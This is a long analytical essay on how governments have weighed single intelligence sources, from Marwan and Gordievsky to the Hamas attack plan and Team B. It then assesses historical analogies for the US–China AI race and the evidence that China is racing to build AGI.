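Ashraf Marwan was President Nasser's son-in-law and later an aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. In 1970 he offered his services to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and over the next three years he gave it Egyptian war plans and records of Sadat's dealings with Moscow. From this material Israel learned that Sadat would not go to war until he had long-range aircraft to strike Israel's airfields and Scud missiles to deter raids on Egyptian cities. Israeli military intelligence also believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis came to call these two beliefs "the Concept".

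Marwan's reports described a conditional intention to go to war, and they were accurate when he made them. But in October 1972 Sadat told his generals that he would fight with the weapons he had, for a limited gain on the far bank of the Suez Canal. Uri Bar-Joseph writes in *The Angel* (2016), a study of Marwan's career, that Marwan reported this change too. Military intelligence analysts still assumed the old condition applied, because they trusted Marwan's earlier documents more than his later ones.

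Israeli officials had some excuse, because Marwan had also warned of attacks in late 1972 and in the spring of 1973, and neither came. In the spring the army made costly preparations against the advice of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, who thought war unlikely. When nothing happened, Zeira's reputation rose. Sadat may well have planned those attacks and put them off, in which case Marwan was reporting honestly, but the officials could see only that no attack had come.

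Late on 5 October 1973 Marwan met Mossad's director, Zvi Zamir, in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day towards sunset. They attacked at two in the afternoon. Plenty of other evidence had also suggested an attack. Aerial photographs showed Egyptian forces massed along the canal in unprecedented strength, the Soviet Union was flying out its advisers' families, and King Hussein of Jordan had told Prime Minister Golda Meir in late September that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Zeira had interpreted these signs in light of the Concept and still rated war improbable on 5 October. Meir's government called up the reserves on the morning of the attack because of Marwan's message, and Bar-Joseph credits those few hours with helping to save the Golan Heights.

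The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed Zeira for holding to the Concept too rigidly. Zeira later argued that Marwan was a double agent whom Egypt used to lull Israel, and that he gave his final warning late and with the wrong hour. Mossad and Bar-Joseph reject this. Egypt's plan depended on surprise, so it is hard to explain why an agent loyal to Sadat would have warned Israel at all. Egypt and Syria had also disagreed about the hour and settled it only days before the attack, which may explain Marwan's error. The case against Zeira does not depend on Marwan's honesty, because Israel could see the build-up on the canal without him.

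### Gordievsky and the war scare of 1983

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered Soviet intelligence to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a nuclear first strike. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had secretly worked for Britain since 1974, passed MI6 the instructions, which included watching for lights on late at the Ministry of Defence and unusual drives for blood donors.

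In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders rehearsed the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky reported that Moscow had sent its stations urgent telegrams wrongly stating that American bases had gone on alert. His account implied that Soviet leaders were afraid and might therefore strike first.

Historians and officials still disagree about how afraid Soviet leaders were during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. Those who take the scare seriously point out that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness during the exercise. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel with access to secret files, concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It also criticised American analysts for dismissing the danger too confidently.

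Those analysts had judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that much of the alarm was meant to influence Western opinion. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), also argues that Able Archer did not bring the two sides close to war. Mark Kramer, a historian of Soviet records, found no sign that the Politburo discussed the exercise. Sergei Akhromeyev, then second in command of the Soviet General Staff, later said he did not remember it.

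The two positions are closer than they look. RYaN is well documented, partly in East German files, and a government does not have its spies watch for a first strike for years unless some of its leaders think one is possible. The evidence that those leaders mistook Able Archer itself for the attack is much weaker. Armies often raise their readiness while a rival holds exercises nearby, so the alerts are almost as consistent with ordinary caution as with panic.

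Gordievsky was well placed to know what Moscow asked its officers to find, but he could not observe the Politburo. He said his colleagues in London did not believe in the threat but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow therefore risked treating reports prompted by its own fears as evidence for those fears.

Britain shared Gordievsky's information with Washington. Reagan wrote in his diary that November that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. He had other reasons, including his growing horror of nuclear war, and it is unclear how much of Gordievsky's reporting he had seen by November. The speech was still a sensible response to an uncertain report, because reassuring Moscow would do little harm if the fear was exaggerated and could do enormous good if it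 was real.

### The Hamas plan

By 2022 Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas attack plan of about 40 pages, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". The *New York Times* described the plan in November 2023. Hamas would open with a rocket barrage, use drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns along the Gaza border, and send large numbers of gunmen across on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. The plan gave no date. Hamas followed it closely on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages.

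Israeli officers thought the document was genuine but believed it described something Hamas would have liked to do and could not. They also thought Hamas did not want a large war, because it was benefiting from Qatari money and from permits for Gazans to work in Israel. These beliefs reinforced each other, since a plan beyond Hamas's means would be weak evidence of what it intended, and officers would have little reason to check its means closely if they thought it was content.

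A written plan is weak evidence of a decision to attack, because armies keep plans for wars they never fight. The officers who first reviewed this one reasonably noted that they could not tell whether Hamas's leaders had adopted it. But in July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that matched the plan in detail. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario imaginary.

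The exercise deserved more weight than he gave it. Hamas might have trained hard for many reasons, such as morale or display, but it was much more likely to rehearse these particular steps if it was preparing to carry them out. The exercise was also direct evidence about Hamas's ability, which officers had doubted when they set the plan aside. The Israeli army's own investigation, published in February 2025, found that the belief in a deterred Hamas had gone largely unchallenged for years. Like the European officials who doubted that Putin would invade Ukraine, the officers had concluded that an attack would not happen because they judged it too difficult.

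### The Long Telegram and its Soviet counterpart

An informant tells officials something new, but some documents become influential by explaining facts that everyone already has. On 22 February 1946 George Kennan, then in charge of the American embassy in Moscow, sent a telegram of some 5,000 words in reply to Washington's request for an explanation of recent Soviet behaviour.

Kennan argued that Soviet hostility came from inside the Soviet system. Its rulers had inherited an old Russian sense of insecurity, and they needed a dangerous outside world to justify their dictatorship, so Western goodwill could not win their trust. But Soviet power was "highly sensitive to logic of force", Kennan wrote, and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. He thought the West was stronger and could hold its position without a general war.

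In December 1945 two State Department specialists, Charles Bohlen and Geroid Robinson, had offered a different reading in a paper that treated Soviet intentions as partly dependent on what the United States did, but it had little influence. Kennan's telegram reached a government that was already losing patience with Moscow and wanted an explanation, and James Forrestal, the navy secretary, had it copied for senior officers. If Kennan had never written it, American policy would probably still have hardened, perhaps with a less coherent argument behind it.

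Stalin's later conduct fits Kennan's description of Soviet caution fairly well. He took his troops out of northern Iran in 1946 under pressure and gave up the blockade of West Berlin in 1949. He approved the attack on South Korea when he thought the Americans would stay out. Nobody can test Kennan's other main claim, that Western behaviour could do little to soften Soviet hostility, because the West did not try a more conciliatory approach for long. Kennan meant political and economic resistance above all, but others used his ideas selectively to justify a worldwide military build-up, which he spent much of his later life objecting to.

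In September 1946 Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent Moscow an analysis of the United States. He wrote that American monopoly capital was driving the country to seek world supremacy, and cited its military budget, its peacetime draft and its plans for hundreds of distant bases. He concluded that the United States was preparing for war with the Soviet Union. Like Kennan in his telegram, Novikov traced the other side's expansion to its political system and said little about how his own government's moves looked from abroad.

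Kennan wrote what he thought, but Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, commissioned Novikov's telegram and told him what line to take. Novikov later wrote that he could call the document his own only with reservations. Molotov could learn almost nothing from its conclusion, because an ambassador under those instructions would have reached it whatever the Americans intended.

Novikov was right that Washington wanted bases around the world and meant to remain the strongest power. American officers had plans for a war with the Soviet Union, but only in case one broke out. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, which a government set on starting a war would hardly have done. Scholars have not shown that the telegram changed Soviet policy, and it may only have told Molotov what he already thought.

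### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts write rival assessments from the same secret material his analysts used. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, became known as Team B. It accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. The panel argued that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

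The panel had no new informant or stolen plan. Its organisers had also picked members known to take a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did, so the fact that they reached a dark conclusion was uninformative, much as it was with Novikov, and only their arguments could have any value.

One of those arguments was good. Soviet military writers did not share the American theory of mutual deterrence, and the Soviet armed forces did prepare to fight with nuclear weapons if a war came. But the panel treated preparation for such a war as willingness to start one. In interviews conducted for the Pentagon after the Cold War, former Soviet officials described leaders who expected nuclear war to be a catastrophe and wanted to avoid it.

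Team B did worse on weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was under half that. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The CIA later reasoned the same way when it decided that Iraq's missing weapons must be well hidden. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, compared Team B's report with later evidence and judged that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong. An internal CIA review found that even the official estimates of the following decade overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise, so Team B had been wrong to push for more alarming ones.

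The official estimate of 1976 was grimmer in tone than earlier ones, though people involved disagree about how much Team B influenced it. Press leaks made the panel's conclusions useful to opponents of arms control, and several of its members later served under Reagan.

| Source | Claim | What else was available | How governments used it | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilea, 1939 | Germany has given Romania an ultimatum | Denials from Bucharest; Polish doubts | Britain sought allies before checking | Almost certainly not, though Germany did want economic control |
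| Colvin, 1939 | Germany may attack Poland within days | Other rumours; false Polish reassurance | Britain hurried its guarantee | Right about the target, wrong about the date |
| Marwan, 1970–73 | Egypt will wait for aircraft and missiles; later, war tomorrow | A visible build-up; Hussein's warning | Israel kept the first claim too long, then acted on the second | Both right when made; the hour was wrong |
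| Gordievsky, 1983 | Moscow fears a first strike | Soviet alerts; sceptical US analysts | Helped encourage Western reassurance | Yes about the search for signs; disputed about the degree of fear |
| Hamas plan, 2022 | How Hamas would attack | A matching exercise in 2023 | Israel judged it beyond Hamas's means | Yes |
| Kennan, 1946 | Moscow is hostile but retreats from strength | The Bohlen–Robinson paper | Gave a hardening policy its rationale | Largely right about caution; the rest is untestable |
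| Novikov, 1946 | Washington seeks supremacy and is preparing for war | American demobilisation | Probably confirmed Molotov's view | Partly about supremacy, no about war |
| Team B, 1976 | Moscow seeks superiority and thinks it can win | The CIA's estimate, from the same data | Strengthened opponents of arms control | Partly about doctrine, largely no about aims and weapons |

### What separated the good uses from the bad

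The table doesn't show how often single sources mislead, because the cases are famous and every verdict was made in hindsight. But the cases do rule out a policy of always believing or always doubting such sources. Britain acted on Tilea's story a day too early. Israel doubted a real plan, and in 1973 it made both mistakes with one source when it kept believing his old reports after they were out of date and discounted his newer ones.

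Sources were most reliable on matters close to what they could see themselves. Gordievsky had the KGB's instructions, and Marwan had access to people who knew the date. Colvin was passing on stories of German troop movements, and the dates he gave ranged from the next day to a week away, which suggests that he was guessing. Tilea was repeating someone else. An official deciding how far to trust a source can often ask how that person would know this particular thing, even if the official cannot find out whether the person is honest.

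It also helped to look for evidence that did not come from the source. Zeira's analysts could have assessed the photographs of the canal without relying on Marwan's reports. The Israeli analyst in 2023 did something similar when she compared the Hamas plan with what Hamas was practising. In March 1939 Halifax could have asked Bucharest about the Romanian minister's story and waited a day for the reply before writing to five capitals. He would have learned that the Romanian government disowned the story.

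How officials respond to a source matters as much as whether they believe it. Reagan's reassurances did no harm even if Gordievsky was exaggerating, and Israel could have sent its reservists home if Marwan had been wrong again. Britain could not easily withdraw its promise to Poland. That is a reason to want better evidence before making a promise than before calling up reservists. Even easily reversed precautions can do harm, though. The false alarm of spring 1973 cost Israel money and left its most sceptical intelligence officer with more authority that October, when he was wrong.

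## Which historical analogies are applied to the AI rivalry, and do they fit?

People who argue about AI policy in Washington and Beijing compare the technology with the atomic bomb, Sputnik, Cold War missiles and electricity. Each comparison implies something about what the other country wants, but the people who use it seldom defend that assumption separately. For example, comparing AI with the atomic bomb suggests that China is probably rushing to build one decisive weapon, while comparing it with electricity suggests that China mainly wants better factories, offices and hospitals.

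### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a similar programme to reach AGI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US officials in 2017 that China already had one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that large companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects", and that nuclear, chemical and biological technologies are a more useful comparison for AI than electricity or the printing press.

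The scientists behind the original Manhattan Project thought they were racing Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German government began a uranium programme the next spring. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) reports that leading scientists warned President Roosevelt that the Germans might be two years ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and was reasoning from what he would have done in the Germans' place. His conclusion also supported faster work on his own project.

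Compton was right that German physicists knew roughly what he knew, but wrong about what they intended. At about the time he wrote, they and their government decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could not make during the war, and that nobody else was likely to manage it either. They kept a modest research programme on reactors.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. The British could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not treat the question as closed while any definite doubt remained. His caution is understandable given what a German bomb could have done, but a failure to find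 anything could never meet that standard. American analysts later treated the empty searches in Iraq in much the same way. In the German case, the lack of evidence was significant because the Americans had learned from their own project how large a bomb programme had to be.

Groves had also set up the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies through Europe and searched laboratories. They found the papers of several German physicists in Strasbourg in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research, as Quinn quotes him. Groves was not fully satisfied until Alsos had captured the German scientists and their equipment the following spring, although the United States had been racing more or less alone since 1942.

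American officials then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than they expected. Soviet spies had worked inside Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, and Stalin had turned a small effort into a crash programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima. So the Manhattan Project had one rival that was not racing and another that began to race in earnest after seeing the weapon work. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, had the Soviet example in mind when he warned that Chinese spies could easily steal from American AI companies, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*.

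The Manhattan Project analogy fits AI in the size of the investment and the fear that a rival will finish first. But the project built a weapon in secret for one customer, whereas AI companies sell their models to the public. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet visible in AI. Everyone could also tell when a country had an atomic bomb, but researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. These differences matter more than the surface similarity in scale. The structural question is whether the first country to finish would gain a lasting advantage. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and did not make the Soviet Union give way in Eastern Europe.

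### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In 2019 The Intercept criticised a Politico article on whether China was about to produce "another Sputnik moment" in AI. Andreessen used the same phrase in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, wrote that China had its own Sputnik moment when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players.

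Sputnik was evidence of Soviet capability, because a rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. Many Americans went further and concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles and would use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

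In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. In June 1961 they estimated 50 to 100 launchers, and that September they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launchers, at Plesetsk, or six counting the pads at its test site.

The early numbers were so high because analysts had little to go on except what Soviet industry could produce. American U-2s had photographed only part of the country before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August the Corona satellite programme recovered its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 satellites had photographed many of the places where analysts suspected missile bases, and the photographs showed very few. Oleg Penkovsky,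 a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and MI6, was also reporting that Khrushchev was bluffing.

The photographs also changed how American officials read Soviet intentions. A government that planned an early attack would have built as many missiles as it could. Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their first model, which was bulky and slow to prepare, and to wait for a better one. American officials also had a stake in the estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

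Some AI comparisons again infer what a rival is doing from what it could do. The Politico article quoted an analyst's warning that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, while US government investment came to several billion. This comparison sets a city's announced plan against federal spending and leaves out American companies. An impressive model is better evidence than an announced plan. Outsiders could run DeepSeek's R1 themselves once it was published, whereas nobody in Washington could test a Soviet rocket. But they could not learn from the model how many chips China had or what its government meant to do with them.

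### Cold War arms control

Satellites also made it possible to limit missiles by treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union still regarded each other as enemies, but they agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which each side could count from orbit. People who apply this history to AI assume that China wants an advantage but also fears a catastrophe, and would accept limits if it could check that the United States was keeping to them.

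*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. Proposals in these works include an inspection agency for AI and a "Chips for Peace" programme, in which member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt nuclear deterrence, arguing that no state would dare to seek dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

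Verification is much harder for AI, which "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues write. Advanced chips are the best thing to count instead, because they are physical objects and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors could count the chips in a building but would find it harder to establish what the software on them can do, and someone could copy a finished model to another site. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build dangerous systems on widely available hardware, so a treaty that relied on counting chips would become less effective.

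A separate difficulty is that the Cold War treaties covered weapons owned by governments, while the leading AI models are owned by companies. According to a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race to AGI that does exist is between companies, most of them based in the United States. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to enforce any agreement on businesses that compete with each other. This is possible, since governments already license private nuclear power stations. But if a Chinese company broke the rules, American officials would have to work out whether Beijing had ordered it, allowed it or failed to notice.

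The history of arms control also suggests that a rival's refusal of an agreement can be weak evidence of its intentions. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the studies that Hatz reviews concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If so, Washington could infer little about Soviet aims from the refusal, since a purely defensive government would also have refused. The same would be true if China rejected an AI agreement that locked in an American lead.

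Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who say AI is too different. She argues that researchers can learn even from policies that would fail if applied to AI, and that bold proposals from the 1940s widen the range of ideas people will discuss. This is a good defence of using the analogy to design treaties, but officials can't use the analogy to find out whether China wants one.

### Electricity and the steam engine

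China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison appeared in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If AI is like these technologies, a country gains most by using it in as many industries as possible, and building the most powerful system first matters less. The usual Chinese term for AGI also suggests broad use, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

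The article is modest evidence of what China intends, because a planning commission would write about economic growth whatever the army or the security services were doing. But it deserves some of the trust that Vansittart gave to speeches meant for Germans, because the commission was writing for Chinese officials who would have to carry out the policy.

Comparing AI to electricity or steam also sounds more peaceful than it is. British steam-powered warships helped defeat China in the First Opium War, and a country that uses AI throughout its economy will probably use it in its armed forces. American officials can want AI to be widely adopted and still see themselves as competing with China. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said that winning the race means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's."

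Rendall and colleagues think AI may be able to speed up its own development. If it can, the comparison with electricity fails, because electricity could not design better power stations by itself. A country whose AI systems did much of its AI research might turn a small lead into a large one, and being first would then matter a great deal. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Whether the bomb or electricity is the better analogy depends more on this disagreement about the technology than on any historical resemblance. To judge China's intentions, though, analysts need to know which comparison its leaders believe. If those leaders think AI is like electricity, they may not race for AGI, even if Americans are right that they should.

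### How four people could read one data centre

Suppose satellite photographs show a new data centre in western China that will use a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Four officials with different analogies in mind could read it like this:

| Analogy | What the data centre seems to show | What would help to test the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | China has begun its sprint for AGI | Whether the state has gathered scarce chips there and closed the site to customers |
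| Sputnik | China is overtaking the United States | How many working chips it holds, and how American sites compare |
| Arms control | China has built something a treaty could limit | Whether Beijing would let inspectors in, and on what terms |
| Electricity | China is adding capacity for its businesses | Who rents the computers, and for what |

The photograph does little to distinguish these readings. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is sprinting for AGI. She believes there is a 90 per cent chance China would build such a centre if it were sprinting, and a 70 per cent chance if it mainly wanted AI to be used widely in the economy. The photograph should raise her estimate only to about 36 per cent.

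Suppose she then learns that the government has moved many of the country's best chips to the site and closed it to customers. If she would expect this half the time in a sprint and one time in twenty otherwise, her estimate should rise to about 85 per cent. If she learns that the government has not done this, her estimate should fall to about 22 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it is worth finding out what the building is for before arguing about which historical period it resembles.

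Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. This is evidence against China having a state-run Manhattan Project for AGI. It is weaker evidence against Chinese companies pursuing AGI, because they could do so in separate data centres, as American companies do.

### Does talk of a race create one?

If leaders on both sides believe they are in a race, each side may speed up because it expects the other to. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of race language from the risks of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. But they saw some basis for the language, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

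Later authors have described how the language could produce a race. American politicians use it to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules. Transformer reported that in 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". China may also take the language seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that an American government project that other countries saw as a Manhattan Project could push China into an arms race, or lead it to threaten sabotage. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but may feel compelled to start.

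There is little direct evidence that Chinese policy has responded in this way. In summer 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by describing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai had complained that this wording made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. The complaint is plausible, but it is one person's remark, reported secondhand, and Chinese participants at such meetings have a reason to blame American policy for their own government's choices.

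History gives the argument more support. The Manhattan Project began partly because of a supposed race with Germany that did not exist, and the bomb it produced set off a real race with the Soviet Union. Kennedy expanded American missile programmes in 1961 as the evidence for a Soviet lead in missiles was collapsing, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build them, including their retreat over Cuba, so the American expansion may only have hastened a build-up that would have happened anyway. In both cases, Soviet leaders were also responding to weapons, which provoke a rival far more than speeches do.

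This difference matters for AI because Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, yet Rendall and colleagues still do not find China clearly racing nine years later. Talk alone therefore seems to be a weak or slow cause of racing. The American restrictions on chip exports that began in October 2022 have given Chinese officials more reason to react. But American policy on chips has been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The two governments also announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, despite years of talk about a race.

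Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that China would come to recognize the importance of AGI. If China will do so regardless of what Americans say, careful language would gain the United States little, and the country could lose time by preparing too slowly. Aschenbrenner also thought that a comfortable lead would let the United States pause for safety work. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would use its lead for safety work. Their objection is persuasive against an American sprint to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the United States could safely stop watching for a Chinese one.

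*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that arms races between existing rivals correlate with a markedly higher probability of war. But it treats it as unsettled whether the AI competition is an arms race or ordinary modernisation, and whether racing would lead to war or to stable deterrence. The correlation also doesn't show that arms races cause wars, since states that expect a war have good reason to arm.

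The claim that Americans largely invented the race rests on fewer independent sources than it seems. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, and Rendall and colleagues quote one of his later works when they make the claim. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article based much of it on a paper she had written with him. He may well be right, and the examples of American companies using China to win contracts and avoid regulation are easy to check, but they are evidence only about Americans. To show that race language changes what China does, a researcher would need something like a dated Chinese document in which an official argues for spending more on AGI because of what Americans had said.

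## What is the belief that China is racing to AGI based on?

American officials who say that China is racing to AGI can cite a Chinese government plan, a private warning from Sam Altman, a widely read essay and a recommendation to Congress. None of the four came from someone known to have seen a Chinese AGI programme, and they support different claims.

### The plan of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI development plan. It aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030, according to *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. American technology and defence circles noticed at once, Transformer recounts. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race.

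The plan is good evidence that Beijing wanted to lead in AI, because its main readers were the Chinese ministries and provinces that had to carry it out. But a country can lead in AI without building AGI, by selling the most software or using AI in the most factories. One of the plan's targets for 2030 was a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, which is a normal goal for an industrial policy. The plan also came out three years before OpenAI's GPT-3 persuaded many American policymakers that AI was improving unusually fast, so it can't show how Chinese leaders responded to that progress.

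### What Altman told intelligence officials

That same summer, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* profile, Altman told US intelligence officials in a meeting that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings and, after one of them, promised to send proof. He never did, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. The profile's reporters discuss their work in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

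Altman told the magazine that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way, which leaves open whether he warned officials about a big Chinese project. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he also called a recent critical profile of him "incendiary".

His claim had nearly every weakness of a reading based on one source. He did not say who had told him, nobody could check what he said, and he was asking for money that the claim would justify. A founder in that position might have said the same thing whether or not the project existed. He may have heard a garbled version of the State Council's plan, which came out that July, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether he did.

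The story has also changed slightly in retelling. In Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, one official looked into the claim and decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026) instead says that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Both articles draw on the *New Yorker* profile, so all three count as one report, and the firmer version is further from the source. One official's failure to find a secret project would not prove much by itself, but a project on the scale of the wartime one would be hard to hide, and no sign of one has become public in the nine years since.

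Altman's claim probably contributes little to the belief today. As far as published accounts show, the officials who heard it asked for proof and got none, and the public learned the details only in 2026, when the belief was already widespread.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, reached many more people. He argued that AI would soon do the work of AI researchers, that progress would then speed up enormously, and that the leading country would gain a decisive military advantage. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to realise this and then compete as hard as it could, by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

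Aschenbrenner was predicting what China would do once its leaders shared his view of AI. He did not claim that they already did, and his talk of China waking up implies that they did not. He based his prediction of a rival's behaviour on his own view of the technology, as Arthur Compton had done with the German bomb. His forecast would fail as Compton's did if Chinese leaders doubted that AGI was near or that the first country to build it would keep its lead.

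Similar ideas were already influential in Washington. In January 2025, Axios wrote that every move by Biden's senior officials was meant to keep China from winning in AI. Transformer describes how some Biden officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever got there first would dominate. Anyone who holds these beliefs will find it plausible that China is racing to AGI before looking at any evidence from China.

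Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund, reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. The fund suggests that he really expects a lot of AI infrastructure to be built, since he would lose money if it weren't. But it isn't evidence of whether China is racing to AGI, because American spending alone could make those investments profitable.

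### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its first recommendation for the year to ask Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted leading AI and cloud companies to receive multiyear contracts and the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority for supplies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

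Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, looked in the report for evidence behind Helberg's statement and found very little about China's intentions. Most of that summarised China's wish for an AI industry that American restrictions could not cripple. Lovely pointed out that wanting to lead the world in AI is different from deliberately trying to build AGI. He asked Helberg for comment but had received no answer by publication.

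This criticism is fair, but it shows only that the commission had not made its case. A supporter of the recommendation could answer that a secret programme would leave few traces in public documents. That is true, but the same could be said of Iraq's suspected weapons, which turned out not to exist. A commission that relies on this argument should say what evidence would change its mind. A better reply is that the United States might want AGI first even if nobody else were trying to build it. The commission would then have to justify the project by weighing its benefits against its dangers, and would not need to claim that China is racing.

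*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could build and protect such a project, mentions the recommendation and Aschenbrenner's essay as part of a growing call for government involvement. The study draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals, to help work out whether an American project could succeed, not whether China has one. A reader who sees the essay, the recommendation and the study together may count three findings about China, when each is mostly an argument about what Americans should do.

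### Two readings of Beijing

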